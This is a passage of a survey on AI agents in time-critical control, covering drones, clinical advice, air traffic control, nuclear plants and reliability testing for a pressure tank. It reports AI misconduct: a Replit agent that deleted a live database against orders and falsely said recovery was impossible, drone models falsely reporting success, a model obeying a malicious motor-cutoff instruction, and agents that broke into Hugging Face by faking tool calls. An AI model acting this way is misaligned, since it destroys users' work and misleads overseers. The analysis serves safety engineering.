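The fast part can also be a trained model. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), a language model processes the instruction and recent history five times a second, while a smaller model chooses driving actions 20 times a second in the CARLA simulator. The smaller model was trained with information that was out of date by varying amounts. Acting on every simulation step helped the car complete 2.5 times as much of its route as a version that skipped frames.

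*LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) uses a language model to assign tasks to the robots and revise the plan when something unexpected happens. Each robot's own controllers carry out the movements.

This division removes the pauses between movements and lets the machine react within a fraction of a second. It also limits the harm when a language model produces no usable answer, which can happen often. In *α³-Bench* (2026), a test of drone agents, 48 percent of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's generations failed, though several other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, had no failures.

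### Wrong goals pursued promptly

A fast controller carries out a bad goal as efficiently as a good one. If a garbled message leads the valve agent to set a target of 14 bar, the controller closes the valve and the tank bursts when the pressure reaches 12 bar. A program could reject any target above 8 bar, but that check would not detect that a target of 5 bar is wrong when the process needs 7.

*Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a failure in simulated drone landings. A program described the camera picture in a short text, which a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, used to determine whether an obstacle could move and how much room the drone should leave around it. A conventional planner then flew the drone. A landing succeeded if the drone touched down within half a metre of the target and stayed at least a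 metre from a person walking nearby.

| System | Open field | Town | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner alone | 34% | 28% | 32% |
| With the unaided language model | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| With retrieved safety notes and a fixed answer format | 96% | 74% | 80% |

Landings were far less successful with the unaided model than with no language model. Cai and colleagues attribute this to hallucinated or malformed answers, but do not give separate counts. The complete system used the same small model, but gave it relevant entries from a collection of safety notes and restricted its answer to a yes or no and a distance.

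An answer took about 0.8 seconds on the drone's computer, and flight control did not wait for it. The system queries the model once for each kind of object and stores the result. This saves time, but a wrong answer about trucks would apply to every truck the drone encounters afterwards.

In a second simulated test, among pedestrians and vehicles in a town, the system cut collisions from 1.35 to 0.45 per flight. The answers for all the objects in the town were already stored, so the language model did not run during these flights. The result supports leaving more room around people, but a short handwritten table could also do that.

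The kind of harm an error causes depends on the layer of the system in which it occurs. *Hierarchical LLM-Driven Control for HAPS-Assisted UAV Networks* (2026) models 30 drones guided by small language models, while a larger one manages their radio connections. Removing the small models' memory of past situations raised the collision rate from 0.07 to 0.19. Removing the large model left the collision rate almost unchanged at 0.08, but the drones overloaded the network 84.5 percent of the time. *Navigating the Clutter* (2026) found that teams of robots still failed at ordering actions and at tasks that depended on one another, even when their movement was more reliable.

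The drone model in *Fly as Instructed* (2026) responds in 92 milliseconds, but it collided in 17.1 percent of episodes designed to test safety, down from 64.1 percent before safety training.

*SAGE-LLM* (2026) removed a separate safety check from a drone system, and safety fell sharply. The check on its own kept the drone safe but made it so cautious that it completed fewer tasks.

### Drones that keep flying while the model decides

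In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) tested the same division of labour in simulation and on real drones. The autopilot kept the aircraft stable, the language model chose commands such as "fly to this point", and a program checked each command before passing it on. In the main experiment, eleven configurations of models from 2025 and 2026 had median decision times between 0.65 and 3.05 seconds.

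In the main simulated test on one type of autopilot, the models made 14,769 calls and named a nonexistent command only four times. False reports of success were much more common. Across all 1,037 scored trials, 27 of them real flights, 123 failed, and the model reported success in 62 of those failures. In the largest group of these, 20 trials, a model treated the autopilot's acceptance of a command as confirmation that the drone had arrived.

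In 30 of the 62 false reports, the models repeated an incorrect success message from the researchers' own program. A fixed script with no language model passed all eight missions it could run, so the models' advantage was that they could understand ordinary language and adapt to new tasks.

The firm limit on the drone's position worked well. In 110 simulated trials, the researchers told the models to fly the drone far outside its permitted area. The models refused 48 times and tried to obey 62 times, and the checking program blocked every attempt. But the limit did not cover the motors. Grok 4.20 obeyed a malicious instruction to cut them in all ten simulated trials with its reasoning switched off, but refused every time with reasoning on.

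The models also kept time poorly. When asked to hover for about ten seconds in simulation, they came within two seconds of that target in only 26 of 110 flights. They had no clock and could let time pass only by making more calls.

For the real flights, Ramos Silva and Burke used three small drones in cages, with a safety pilot who could take over by radio. Of the 27 scored flights, 25 succeeded. In a separate timing review, models met all five requests to wait for a minimum time when the prompt told them to keep checking, but missed both deadlines. One decision and one command together took at least 1.9 seconds on one drone and 4.6 seconds on another. In one flight, DeepSeek v4-pro sent the right command, but the drone had sunk to the ground 0.67 seconds earlier. On landing, the autopilot switched off the motors 1.3 to 5.0 seconds before the model's command to do so arrived.

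The autopilot, the checking program and the language model all failed to detect one fault. Nearby electronics had heated a drone's barometer, the air-pressure sensor it used to measure height. At take-off, the propellers cooled the sensor, and its height reading rose as if the drone were climbing too high. The autopilot made the drone descend, while the displayed height stayed steady. During the same session, a language-model agent found the cause by comparing the sensor's temperature with the error in height, and the pilot confirmed it by cooling the drone before another flight.

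## Evidence from tasks with minutes to decide and serious harm from error

A doctor choosing a drug can wait ten seconds for an answer, and power plant operators usually can too. A false statement or an omission in such work can do lasting harm, but people often have time to check an answer before acting on it. The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers have mostly tested single answers rather than agents.

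### What medical advice leaves out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed to prevent patients from being identified. For each case, three physicians rated a list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by the harm that could follow from taking or omitting them. An action counted towards severe harm only if all three rated the potential harm as severe.

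The researchers put these cases, and 1,000 variants with irrelevant details changed, to 20 recent language models and four medical tools that look up sources before answering. Each system answered each case once. Following the answers would have risked severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. The four medical tools had the lowest rates.

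More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. Because omissions are not hallucinations, a program that looks for invented facts would miss them. At the tank, the equivalent would be a message that gives the correct pressure but does not mention the jammed valve.

The rates probably overstate actual harm. The grading program often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The results therefore describe what could happen if a doctor treated each answer as complete.

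Wu and colleagues also had models review one another's answers. This reduced potential harm only when a strong model made the final revision. Combinations of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work, probably because the combined models made different errors.

### Advice in working clinics

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) examines advice that GPT-4o gave to staff at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. They could click a button to send the patient's notes, without identifying details, to the model and get a single answer. They used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations, and a panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 of them.

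The panel found hallucinations in 50 answers (3.4 percent). In one, the model read "FGC" as female genital circumcision, although the clinician meant "fair general condition". The panel found harmful recommendations in 115 answers (7.8 percent) and considered 37 of these a major safety concern. At least 65 of the harmful answers therefore contained no hallucination. The most common problems were recommending unsuitable drugs and omitting an important possible diagnosis. Follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm as a result.

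There was no comparison group without the tool, but before the clinicians consulted the model, their notes already raised a safety concern in 37 percent of cases. The model's advice reduced an existing risk in 118 consultations, and harmful advice reached the final notes in 67.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial in the same clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

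Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the model and 2.0 percent in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, they estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the model. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial established neither a benefit nor a harm. Fourteen patients with the model were hospitalized or died, compared with 17 without it. Independent reviewers linked none of these events to the model, but the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm.

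The model improved the clinicians' written diagnoses and treatment plans without lengthening the median consultation, which was 11 minutes in both groups. It did not clearly improve patients' health, which is a reason not to judge such a tool by the quality of its text.

### Sorting emergencies

Emergency department staff have less time to decide. They sort arriving patients by urgency on a five-level scale, and a patient placed too low may get worse while waiting. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven language models' ratings with those that physicians had given 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. The best two models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same level as the physicians in 61.7 percent of cases.

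This was again a test of single answers, run on hospital records after the event. The physicians' ratings were treated as correct, although physicians also make mistakes. The agreement rate also does not distinguish between rating a sprained ankle too high, which wastes some staff time, and rating a heart attack too low, which can kill the patient.

Telephone dispatchers have even less information, because they cannot see the patient. *DispatchMAS*, which applies a team of AI agents to emergency medical calls, lists vague descriptions of symptoms, language differences and distressed callers as the usual difficulties. It also notes that existing protocols have shown limited ability to identify cardiac arrest. A fair test of dispatch agents would therefore compare them with human dispatchers using those protocols rather than with perfect answers. The Thessaloniki results cannot replace such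 a test, because those models received notes that medical staff had already written.

### Sounding like a controller

Air traffic controllers speak to pilots in short, standardized phrases. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models could fill the controller's role. They transcribed the 36 exchanges between pilot and controllers from a real flight of a small Cessna around San Francisco Bay. The models received the pilot's messages one at a time and wrote the controller's replies.

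This test falls between a test of single answers and a test of agents. Each model had the conversation history, but the pilot's lines came from the transcript and did not change in response to the model. A real pilot would have questioned a confusing instruction and might have followed a wrong one.

GPT-5.5 scored the replies from 1 to 5. The models got about 4.1 both for using the aircraft's callsign properly and for brevity, but only 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. The best model overall, GPT-5.4, got 2.86 for correctness. These scores cover only the replies closest to the real controller's words in each test condition, so the average reply was probably worse.

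A human expert rated 180 of the judged replies. The sample included both good and bad replies, so its averages differ from those for all the judged replies.

| Quality of the reply | GPT-5.5 | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Callsign handling | 4.43 | 4.86 |
| Standard phrasing | 3.24 | 4.30 |
| Correct instruction | 2.89 | 3.79 |
| Overall | 3.12 | 3.91 |

The expert was more lenient than GPT-5.5 but also ranked correctness last. The expert could see GPT-5.5's scores while rating, which may have inflated the agreement between them. Even so, the pattern is worrying for safety, because people tend to check a fluent message less carefully than a clumsy one.

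Early mistakes also led to later ones, at least with the longest and strictest set of instructions. In one conversation, a model answered "Roger" three times in a row and failed to end the radar service or hand the pilot over to the next controller, at Hayward. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with what the real controller had said, it gave the correct instruction and radio frequency. With these instructions, all nine models came closer to the real controller's words when given the correct history, but the history made little difference with simpler instructions.

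This resembles the addition task, in which models made more errors after seeing their own errors. But the correct history contained wind reports and altimeter settings, and the models began to offer such information too, with invented values. Their average score for avoiding hallucination fell from 2.9 to 2.4.

The models' median response times ranged from 0.26 to 1.74 seconds, so delay was not the main problem. None of the models had the radar, live traffic or current weather data that controllers use, so they could not have known some of the correct instructions. A system connected to those sources might do much better, but it would need its own test. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping current models out of the control loop and using them to draft routine messages, support training or screen recordings.

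### Agents in a nuclear control room

Several groups have proposed language models for nuclear plants, and some have tried them on test equipment. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), a model received 31 live measurements from a laboratory loop that imitates part of a small reactor. When the instruments showed voltage and current but no power output, the model correctly attributed this to fully inserted control rods rather than a fault. It also flagged impossible readings, such as negative flow. This single example shows that a model can interpret such data, but not how often it would be wrong.

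*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) describes a model that proposes settings for a reactor. The paper recommends that operators try each proposal in a detailed simulator before approving it. It also acknowledges that operators cannot tell the model's confident proposals from uncertain guesses, and that sequences such as start-up or emergency shutdown still need testing. *NuHF Claw* (2026) proposes safety limits on an agent's recommendations, based partly on a running estimate of the operator's mental state.

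*Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for a team of agents. In this design, several agents and a plant's operators share chat rooms that run alongside the existing control room. The agents may read plant data, alarms and procedures, summarize the operators' discussions, and challenge one another's claims, but they may not send commands to the plant.

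Each agent has a narrow job. One follows alarms but may not guess at their cause unless someone asks. Another looks up procedures and must check current data before saying that the plant meets a procedure's conditions. A coordinator combines their reports for the operators, and a reviewer looks for old readings and unsupported conclusions.

Hildebrandt's main concern is that the situation can change while an agent is writing. Every plant reading must therefore include its time, signal name and source system. The designers set an age limit for each kind of reading, and the software warns the operators when a reading is older than that. Procedures must include their revision number, and anything an agent takes from the operators' conversation is treated as unconfirmed until a person confirms it.

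An agent with nothing to add also needs to send a short "pass" message, so that the operators can tell it from one that has crashed or is still computing. Without that message, others might mistake a missing answer for agreement.

The paper discusses when agents should interrupt an operator. It gives no threshold, but sets conditions for each agent to speak. The alarm agent, for example, speaks when an alarm appears, changes priority or remains unacknowledged, and otherwise passes. Operators can pause all the agents, ask what has changed since a certain time, and then let them continue. The paper doesn't resolve the hardest case, in which a dozen alarms change within a minute and each change meets the alarm agent's condition for speaking.

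Hildebrandt reports no test of the design, but he suggests what one should measure, including how often agents rely on outdated information, how many claims lack support, and how long a returning operator needs to understand the situation. His rules address several failures that researchers have measured elsewhere. However, the extra messages and checks would also take up operators' attention, and nobody has measured how much in this design.

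### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people write and run software in a web browser. According to his posts on X, he had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

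Several faults contributed to the deletion. The agent did not follow an instruction, which is a serious error but not in itself a hallucination. Its permissions were too broad, because an agent that is still developing an application does not need to delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion should never have been possible and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases. That separation would prevent such a deletion regardless of the agent's errors.

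The hallucination was the agent's false statement about restoring the data. If Lemkin had believed it, it could have done more damage than the deletion, because he would have had no reason to try the backup. After an incident, people should therefore check the state of a system in its own logs and recovery tools rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, by contrast, seem to have faked tool calls deliberately, so better information about the state of the system would probably not have stopped them.

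### Whether people catch the errors

Most proposals for these fields rely on a person to review what the model produces, which can remove many errors. *For the record*, a survey of software that writes medical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent.

A reviewer can check an invented statement against the patient's record, but nothing in the draft shows that a statement is missing. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts that found one invention (a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied) and six omissions. Six physicians each turned the draft with the invention into a final note, and all but the least experienced removed the invention. The omissions seem to have been minor, because physicians who wrote their notes without the model left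 out the same items in 21 of 36 cases.

Specialists also seem to handle difficult cases fairly well. In the randomized trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of a model's responses. They often described these as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. Cardiologists overseeing the model caught most hallucinations, and there were fewer errors overall. The 6.5 percent includes only hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed and reported.

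People do worse when a system they trust gives them a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

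| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were categories, not written arguments. The review describes it as plausible that fluent text makes people trust wrong advice even more, but found no study that tested this directly.

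A physician who agrees with an assistant's wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 physicians conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an assistant running on GPT-4o models listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it produced suggestions but did not show them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 percent of consultations where they could see it and 38.8 percent where they could not.

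Many of the shared errors would therefore have happened anyway, because the cases were hard for both the physicians and the model. The remaining gap of 17 percentage points suggests that the display influenced some physicians, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Overall, the assistant helped the physicians, who listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with it and 62.3 percent without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7 percent longer. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, so an independent replication would be useful.

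Similarly, in the first Kenyan study, clinicians adopted harmful advice, at least in part, in 58 percent of the cases where the model gave it, but adopted helpful advice in only 22 percent. One possible reason is that harmful advice often required no change to the clinician's plan, whereas helpful advice did. Most of the major safety concerns that Agweyu and colleagues audited involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down.

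People who review a model's output can also be too sceptical of it. In the Kenyan trial, the tool raised a red alert when the model flagged something in the notes as wrong or dangerous. Experts assessed 1,000 of these alerts and considered the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in only 42. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 716 cases.

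Wu and colleagues randomly varied which resources 101 American physicians could use for each of six cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their treatment plans, but the physicians often omitted suitable recommendations from the model. If they had included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's own answers. When they used the model, they exchanged only 1.8 rounds of messages with it on average.

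None of these experiments compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones, so they do not measure the effect of time pressure, but there is reason to expect that it makes review worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its answers are harder to verify. A shortage of time makes any answer harder to verify. The paper also reports that showing people the system's reasons does not reliably help.

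Careful review can also take up much of the available time. In one simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note. That would be about 40 percent of the typical 11-minute consultation in the Kenyan trial. If a clinic introduces such a tool to see more patients, its staff may lose the time they need to find the tool's errors.

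## What must be shown before such an agent is deployed

Reviewers miss some errors, so the engineers at the tank need evidence about the agents before connecting them to the valve. An average score is not enough, because it does not show how serious the failures are. Handling 99 percent of test incidents correctly is an excellent result if the agents open the valve slightly late in the other 1 percent, but a disaster if the tank bursts. Nor does the average show whether the failures are limited to one recognisable kind of incident, which the engineers could leave to a conventional controller, or could happen at any time.

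### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

Even a perfect score proves little if the test is short. If a team fails in a share *p* of incidents and the trials are independent, it has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of completing *n* trials without a failure. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows at 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

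The approximation is good for about 30 trials or more.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The GPT-4 teams in the bomb-disposal game defused every bomb in all three trials of each condition. A team that failed in 63 percent of missions would have a one-in-20 chance of succeeding in three trials in a row.

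If each trial at the tank takes a minute in real time, 30,000 trials take 500 hours, or about three weeks on one simulator. A single failure among them raises the limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 10,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives between 10,000 and 100,000 as the number of trials needed for 99 percent confidence in a strict limit on software failures.

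Repeating a trial adds less evidence than running an independent one. If the engineers run 30 different incidents ten times each, and the outcome depends mostly on the incident, the 300 trials provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials would. The failure rate could then be as high as 9.5 percent.

Engineers can sometimes test the parts of a system separately and calculate a limit for the whole, as *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) describes for conventional software. But they need to know how failures of the parts combine. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents without evidence that they fail independently, because agents running on the same model often fail together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for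 Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The tank's agents therefore have to be tested together.

### When the tests differ from real use

The calculation applies only to incidents like those in the test. Suppose the pressure rises slowly in all 300 test incidents, but in real use it rises quickly one time in ten, and the team fails in half of those cases. The real failure rate is then at least 5 percent, although the test seemed to show that it was at most 1 percent. Adding more slow incidents would make the test look more convincing without correcting this error.

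Engineers also cannot list every kind of failure in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for deciding when to stop testing. As results come in, the method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next case will produce a new kind of failure, and testing stops when this limit falls below a chosen threshold. The limit has to come from the results. Without assumptions about the inputs, nobody can set a useful one beforehand, because there could always be so many rare kinds of failure that the tests would miss nearly all of them. The method assumes that the test cases come from a fixed, stated distribution, so it would not detect the missing fast incidents either.

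When a checker blocks some commands, the errors that matter are those in the commands it lets through. Suppose the team gives 100 commands, ten of them wrong, and the checker blocks 50, including four of the wrong ones. Six of the remaining 50 are wrong, so the error rate has risen from 10 to 12 percent. For this reason, *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which AI answers to release, requires experts to assess the answers that its rule would release.

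The evidence also goes out of date when the system changes. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend documenting any change to the model, prompts, tools or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. If the company behind the model updates it, a record of 30,000 clean trials describes only the earlier version.

### The slowest answers

The same reasoning applies to delay. Suppose one model usually answers in 2 seconds but takes longer than 25 seconds in one call out of 100, while another usually takes 5 seconds and never more than 8. The valve agent must respond within 25 seconds, so the second model is the better choice despite its higher median delay.

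A small share of slow calls becomes a large share of runs. If 1 percent of calls miss the deadline independently, the chance that a run with 20 calls contains at least one miss is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

To keep this below 1 percent, no more than about one call in 2,000 may be late. Showing that with 95 percent confidence takes about 6,000 calls with none late.

Slow calls often come in clusters, for example when a remote service is overloaded. If the service is slow throughout 1 percent of runs and fast in the rest, only those slow runs contain missed deadlines, but each may contain 20 in a row. A default action that protects the tank during one missed call may not protect it during 20 in a row.

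The engineers should also count a call that never returns as a miss. Leaving it out of the statistics because it has no finishing time would hide the worst cases. They should measure delay during simulated emergencies too, when many alarms may lengthen the input and several agents may call the model at once.

### What current reliability tests measure

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran the agents on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and assessed the agents on 12 measures in four groups.

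| Group | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs of a task had the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Agents often failed at tasks they could solve |
| Robustness | How much accuracy fell with faulty tools, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
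| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matched its success | Confidence matched average success better in recent models, but did not reliably separate successes from failures |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious this was | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

For consistency of outcome, a task in which the agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs scores

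$$C = (2p-1)^2$$

An agent that always solves six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four gets a perfect score of 1 for consistency. An agent that solves each task in three runs out of five has the same average success rate, 60 percent, but scores 0.04. The first agent is easier to use safely because its operators can find out which tasks not to give it.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, even as accuracy rose. Reliability gains were moderate on customer service tasks and almost absent on the GAIA benchmark. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

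Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall average. They calculate the safety score by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that causes the worst possible harm in 1 percent of tasks therefore scores 0.99, which looks excellent, but that rate of harm would be unacceptable at the tank.

These results are a useful warning but not a safety test. The 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks, are too few to detect rare failures, and a language model judged the violations. The researchers used one agent design per benchmark. They measured how much running time varied but did not count a late answer as a failure.

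Pan, Hong and Xie favour a stricter measure, the share of tasks in which all *k* repeated trials succeed without harmful side effects. An agent that succeeds in 90 percent of independent trials will succeed in all five of a set of five only 59 percent of the time. They also want testers to define what counts as a failure, the operating conditions and the evidence before making any claim about reliability. For the tank, a failure might be any pressure above 9 bar, and the conditions might include a maximum rise of 0.5 bar a second.

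### A test plan for the tank

The engineers need a simulator that runs in real time. Pan, Hong and Xie suggest injecting three kinds of fault: a component stops, a message is missing, or a value is wrong. The plan below combines these faults with delay and long runs.

| Test | What the engineers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Live clock | Run each incident with the clock running and again with it paused | Whether delay caused a failure |
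| Injected delay | Add 5, 10 and 20 seconds to answers and messages | How much delay the team can tolerate |
| Lost message | Delete a gauge report or stop the gauge agent | Whether the team notices the silence |
| False message | Change 8.4 bar to 6.4 | Whether anything compares the message with the gauge |
| Long run | Report a jammed valve on the first day and raise the pressure on the third | Whether the team still uses the report |
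| Repeated trials | Repeat every test, and keep adding new incidents | How much the outcome varies between runs and between incidents |

The long runs can take less than three days. The engineers can speed through the quiet hours and switch to real time shortly before the pressure rises, as long as the agents still write the notes and summaries they would have written at normal speed.

For each failure, the log must contain the actual pressure and the times of the reading, message, answer and valve movement. The engineers can then separately count hallucinated actions, actions based on stale readings and plain mistakes. They must also count *missing actions*, where no valid command arrived by the deadline. A command that is both hallucinated and late belongs in two counts. If a false message misled the valve agent, the engineers should note the sender in the count.

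The engineers should also divide each count by the right total. For missing actions, that is the number of times the tank needed a command, because dividing by the number of commands given would make a silent agent look better than it is.

Engineers can greatly reduce the number of trials needed by injecting faults. Suppose messages get lost in one incident out of 1,000, and the engineers want this fault to cause a failure in fewer than one incident out of 10,000. The team must then fail in fewer than 10 percent of the incidents with a lost message. The engineers can show this at 95 percent confidence if they delete a message in each of 29 trials and the team copes every time. If they waited for messages to get lost by chance, they would need about 29,000 incidents to see 29 with a lost message. This method works only if the engineers know how often messages get lost in real use and if the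 deleted messages resemble those.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, with more harm possible at each stage. After the simulator, the team could propose commands at the real tank while the existing controls operate the valve. This would test how the team responds to real readings, but not the effects of its own commands. The engineers could then let the team operate the valve within narrow limits.

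Monitoring has to continue after deployment, and failures still need to be counted relative to use. Pan, Hong and Xie illustrate this with 479 cases in which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between 2017 and 2019. The four companies rank differently by total events than by events per mile. At the tank, the equivalent of mileage would be hours in operation or incidents needing a command.

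### What happens when no good answer arrives

Some answers will be late or missing in any realistic test, so the engineers must choose a default action. The effect of doing nothing depends on the state of the tank. Leaving the valve as it is can burst the tank if the valve is closed and the pressure is rising, and empties the tank if the valve is fully open and the pressure is already falling. The default should therefore depend on a direct reading of the gauge.

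| When no valid command arrives | Default action |
|---|---|
| Pressure above 8 bar | Open the valve fully and raise an alarm |
| Pressure between 4 and 8 bar | Leave the valve where it is and keep reading the gauge |
| Pressure below 4 bar | Close the valve and raise an alarm |
| No gauge reading | Open the valve and raise an alarm, if a burst would be worse than releasing the gas |

The last row depends on the hazard. If the gas is poisonous, opening the valve could injure people nearby, so the engineers would have to send the gas somewhere safe. Similarly, braking is a reasonable default for a car in an empty parking lot but can cause a crash on a motorway.

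An expiry time tells the interface when to use the default. The age at which a reading becomes useless depends on how large an error the decision can tolerate and how fast the value can change:

$$t_{\max} = \frac{\text{tolerable error}}{\text{fastest rate of change}}$$

If the valve agent can tolerate an error of 1 bar and the pressure rises by at most 0.1 bar a second, a reading stays usable for 10 seconds. The team's action age is 23 seconds, so the interface would reject every command and always apply the default instead. The engineers would then have to speed up the team or give it a task that tolerates more delay, such as choosing the target pressure.

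Each command needs its own expiry time. Otherwise, a valve opened by a correct command could keep releasing gas long after the agent has crashed. When the command expires, a controller that reads the gauge should resume operating the valve.

Fixed limits have to be enforced outside the model. Pan, Hong and Xie propose describing an agent's duties as carefully as those of a junior operator, but restricting its permissions like those of an untrusted program. The agent must not be able to change or switch off the program that checks its commands.

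A program that only rejects commands cannot help when no command arrives, so the tank also needs a device that acts without one. Suppose a pressure switch opens the valve at 9 bar, whatever the agents do. The valve takes 3 seconds to open, so at a rise of 0.1 bar a second the pressure reaches only 9.3 bar. The switch would be too late if the pressure rose by 1 bar a second or more, so the engineers must know how fast the pressure can rise.

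Such a device also lowers the reliability that must be shown for the agents. If the team fails in one incident out of 100 and the switch independently fails in one out of 1,000, both fail together in one out of 100,000. About 300 trials without a failure would then be enough to support the team's figure. But the tank has only one relief valve. If that valve jams in one incident out of 1,000, neither the agents nor the switch can open it, and the combined failure rate cannot be much lower than one in 1,000. A second relief valve that opens mechanically would improve safety more than a better model would.

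Handing over to a person works only if the person has time to act. An operator who needs two minutes to understand the situation cannot save a tank that will burst in 36 seconds. The controller must hold the pressure in the meantime, or the alarm must come much earlier. The alarm should also include the current pressure, the valve's position and the last command, so that the operator does not have to work them out from the agents' messages.

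### What safety standards and regulators ask for

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), usually called IEC 61508, is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. It assigns each *safety function*, such as opening a valve before a tank bursts, one of four safety integrity levels. Each level sets a target limit on how often the function fails dangerously, with separate targets for functions that seldom have to act and those that act often or continuously. The standard also specifies how independent the system's assessors must be.

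These targets require far lower failure rates than agents have shown in tests. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, lists the hourly limits for dangerous random hardware failures in *IEC 62061*, its page about the related standard for machinery. The least strict level allows fewer than one such failure in 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence from operation alone would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours for key aircraft components.

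The comparison is imperfect because a language model's errors are not random hardware failures. The same misleading message could cause the same error in every copy of a model, whereas a worn part fails in one machine. IEC 61508 has a separate part on software, so a good test score alone would not satisfy it.

The standard does offer a way to use a less reliable component. According to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), a control system that contains safety functions must keep failures of lower-level functions from affecting higher-level ones. At the tank, the valve agent could adjust the pressure in normal operation while the switch and the mechanical valve provided protection, as long as nothing the agent did could disable them.

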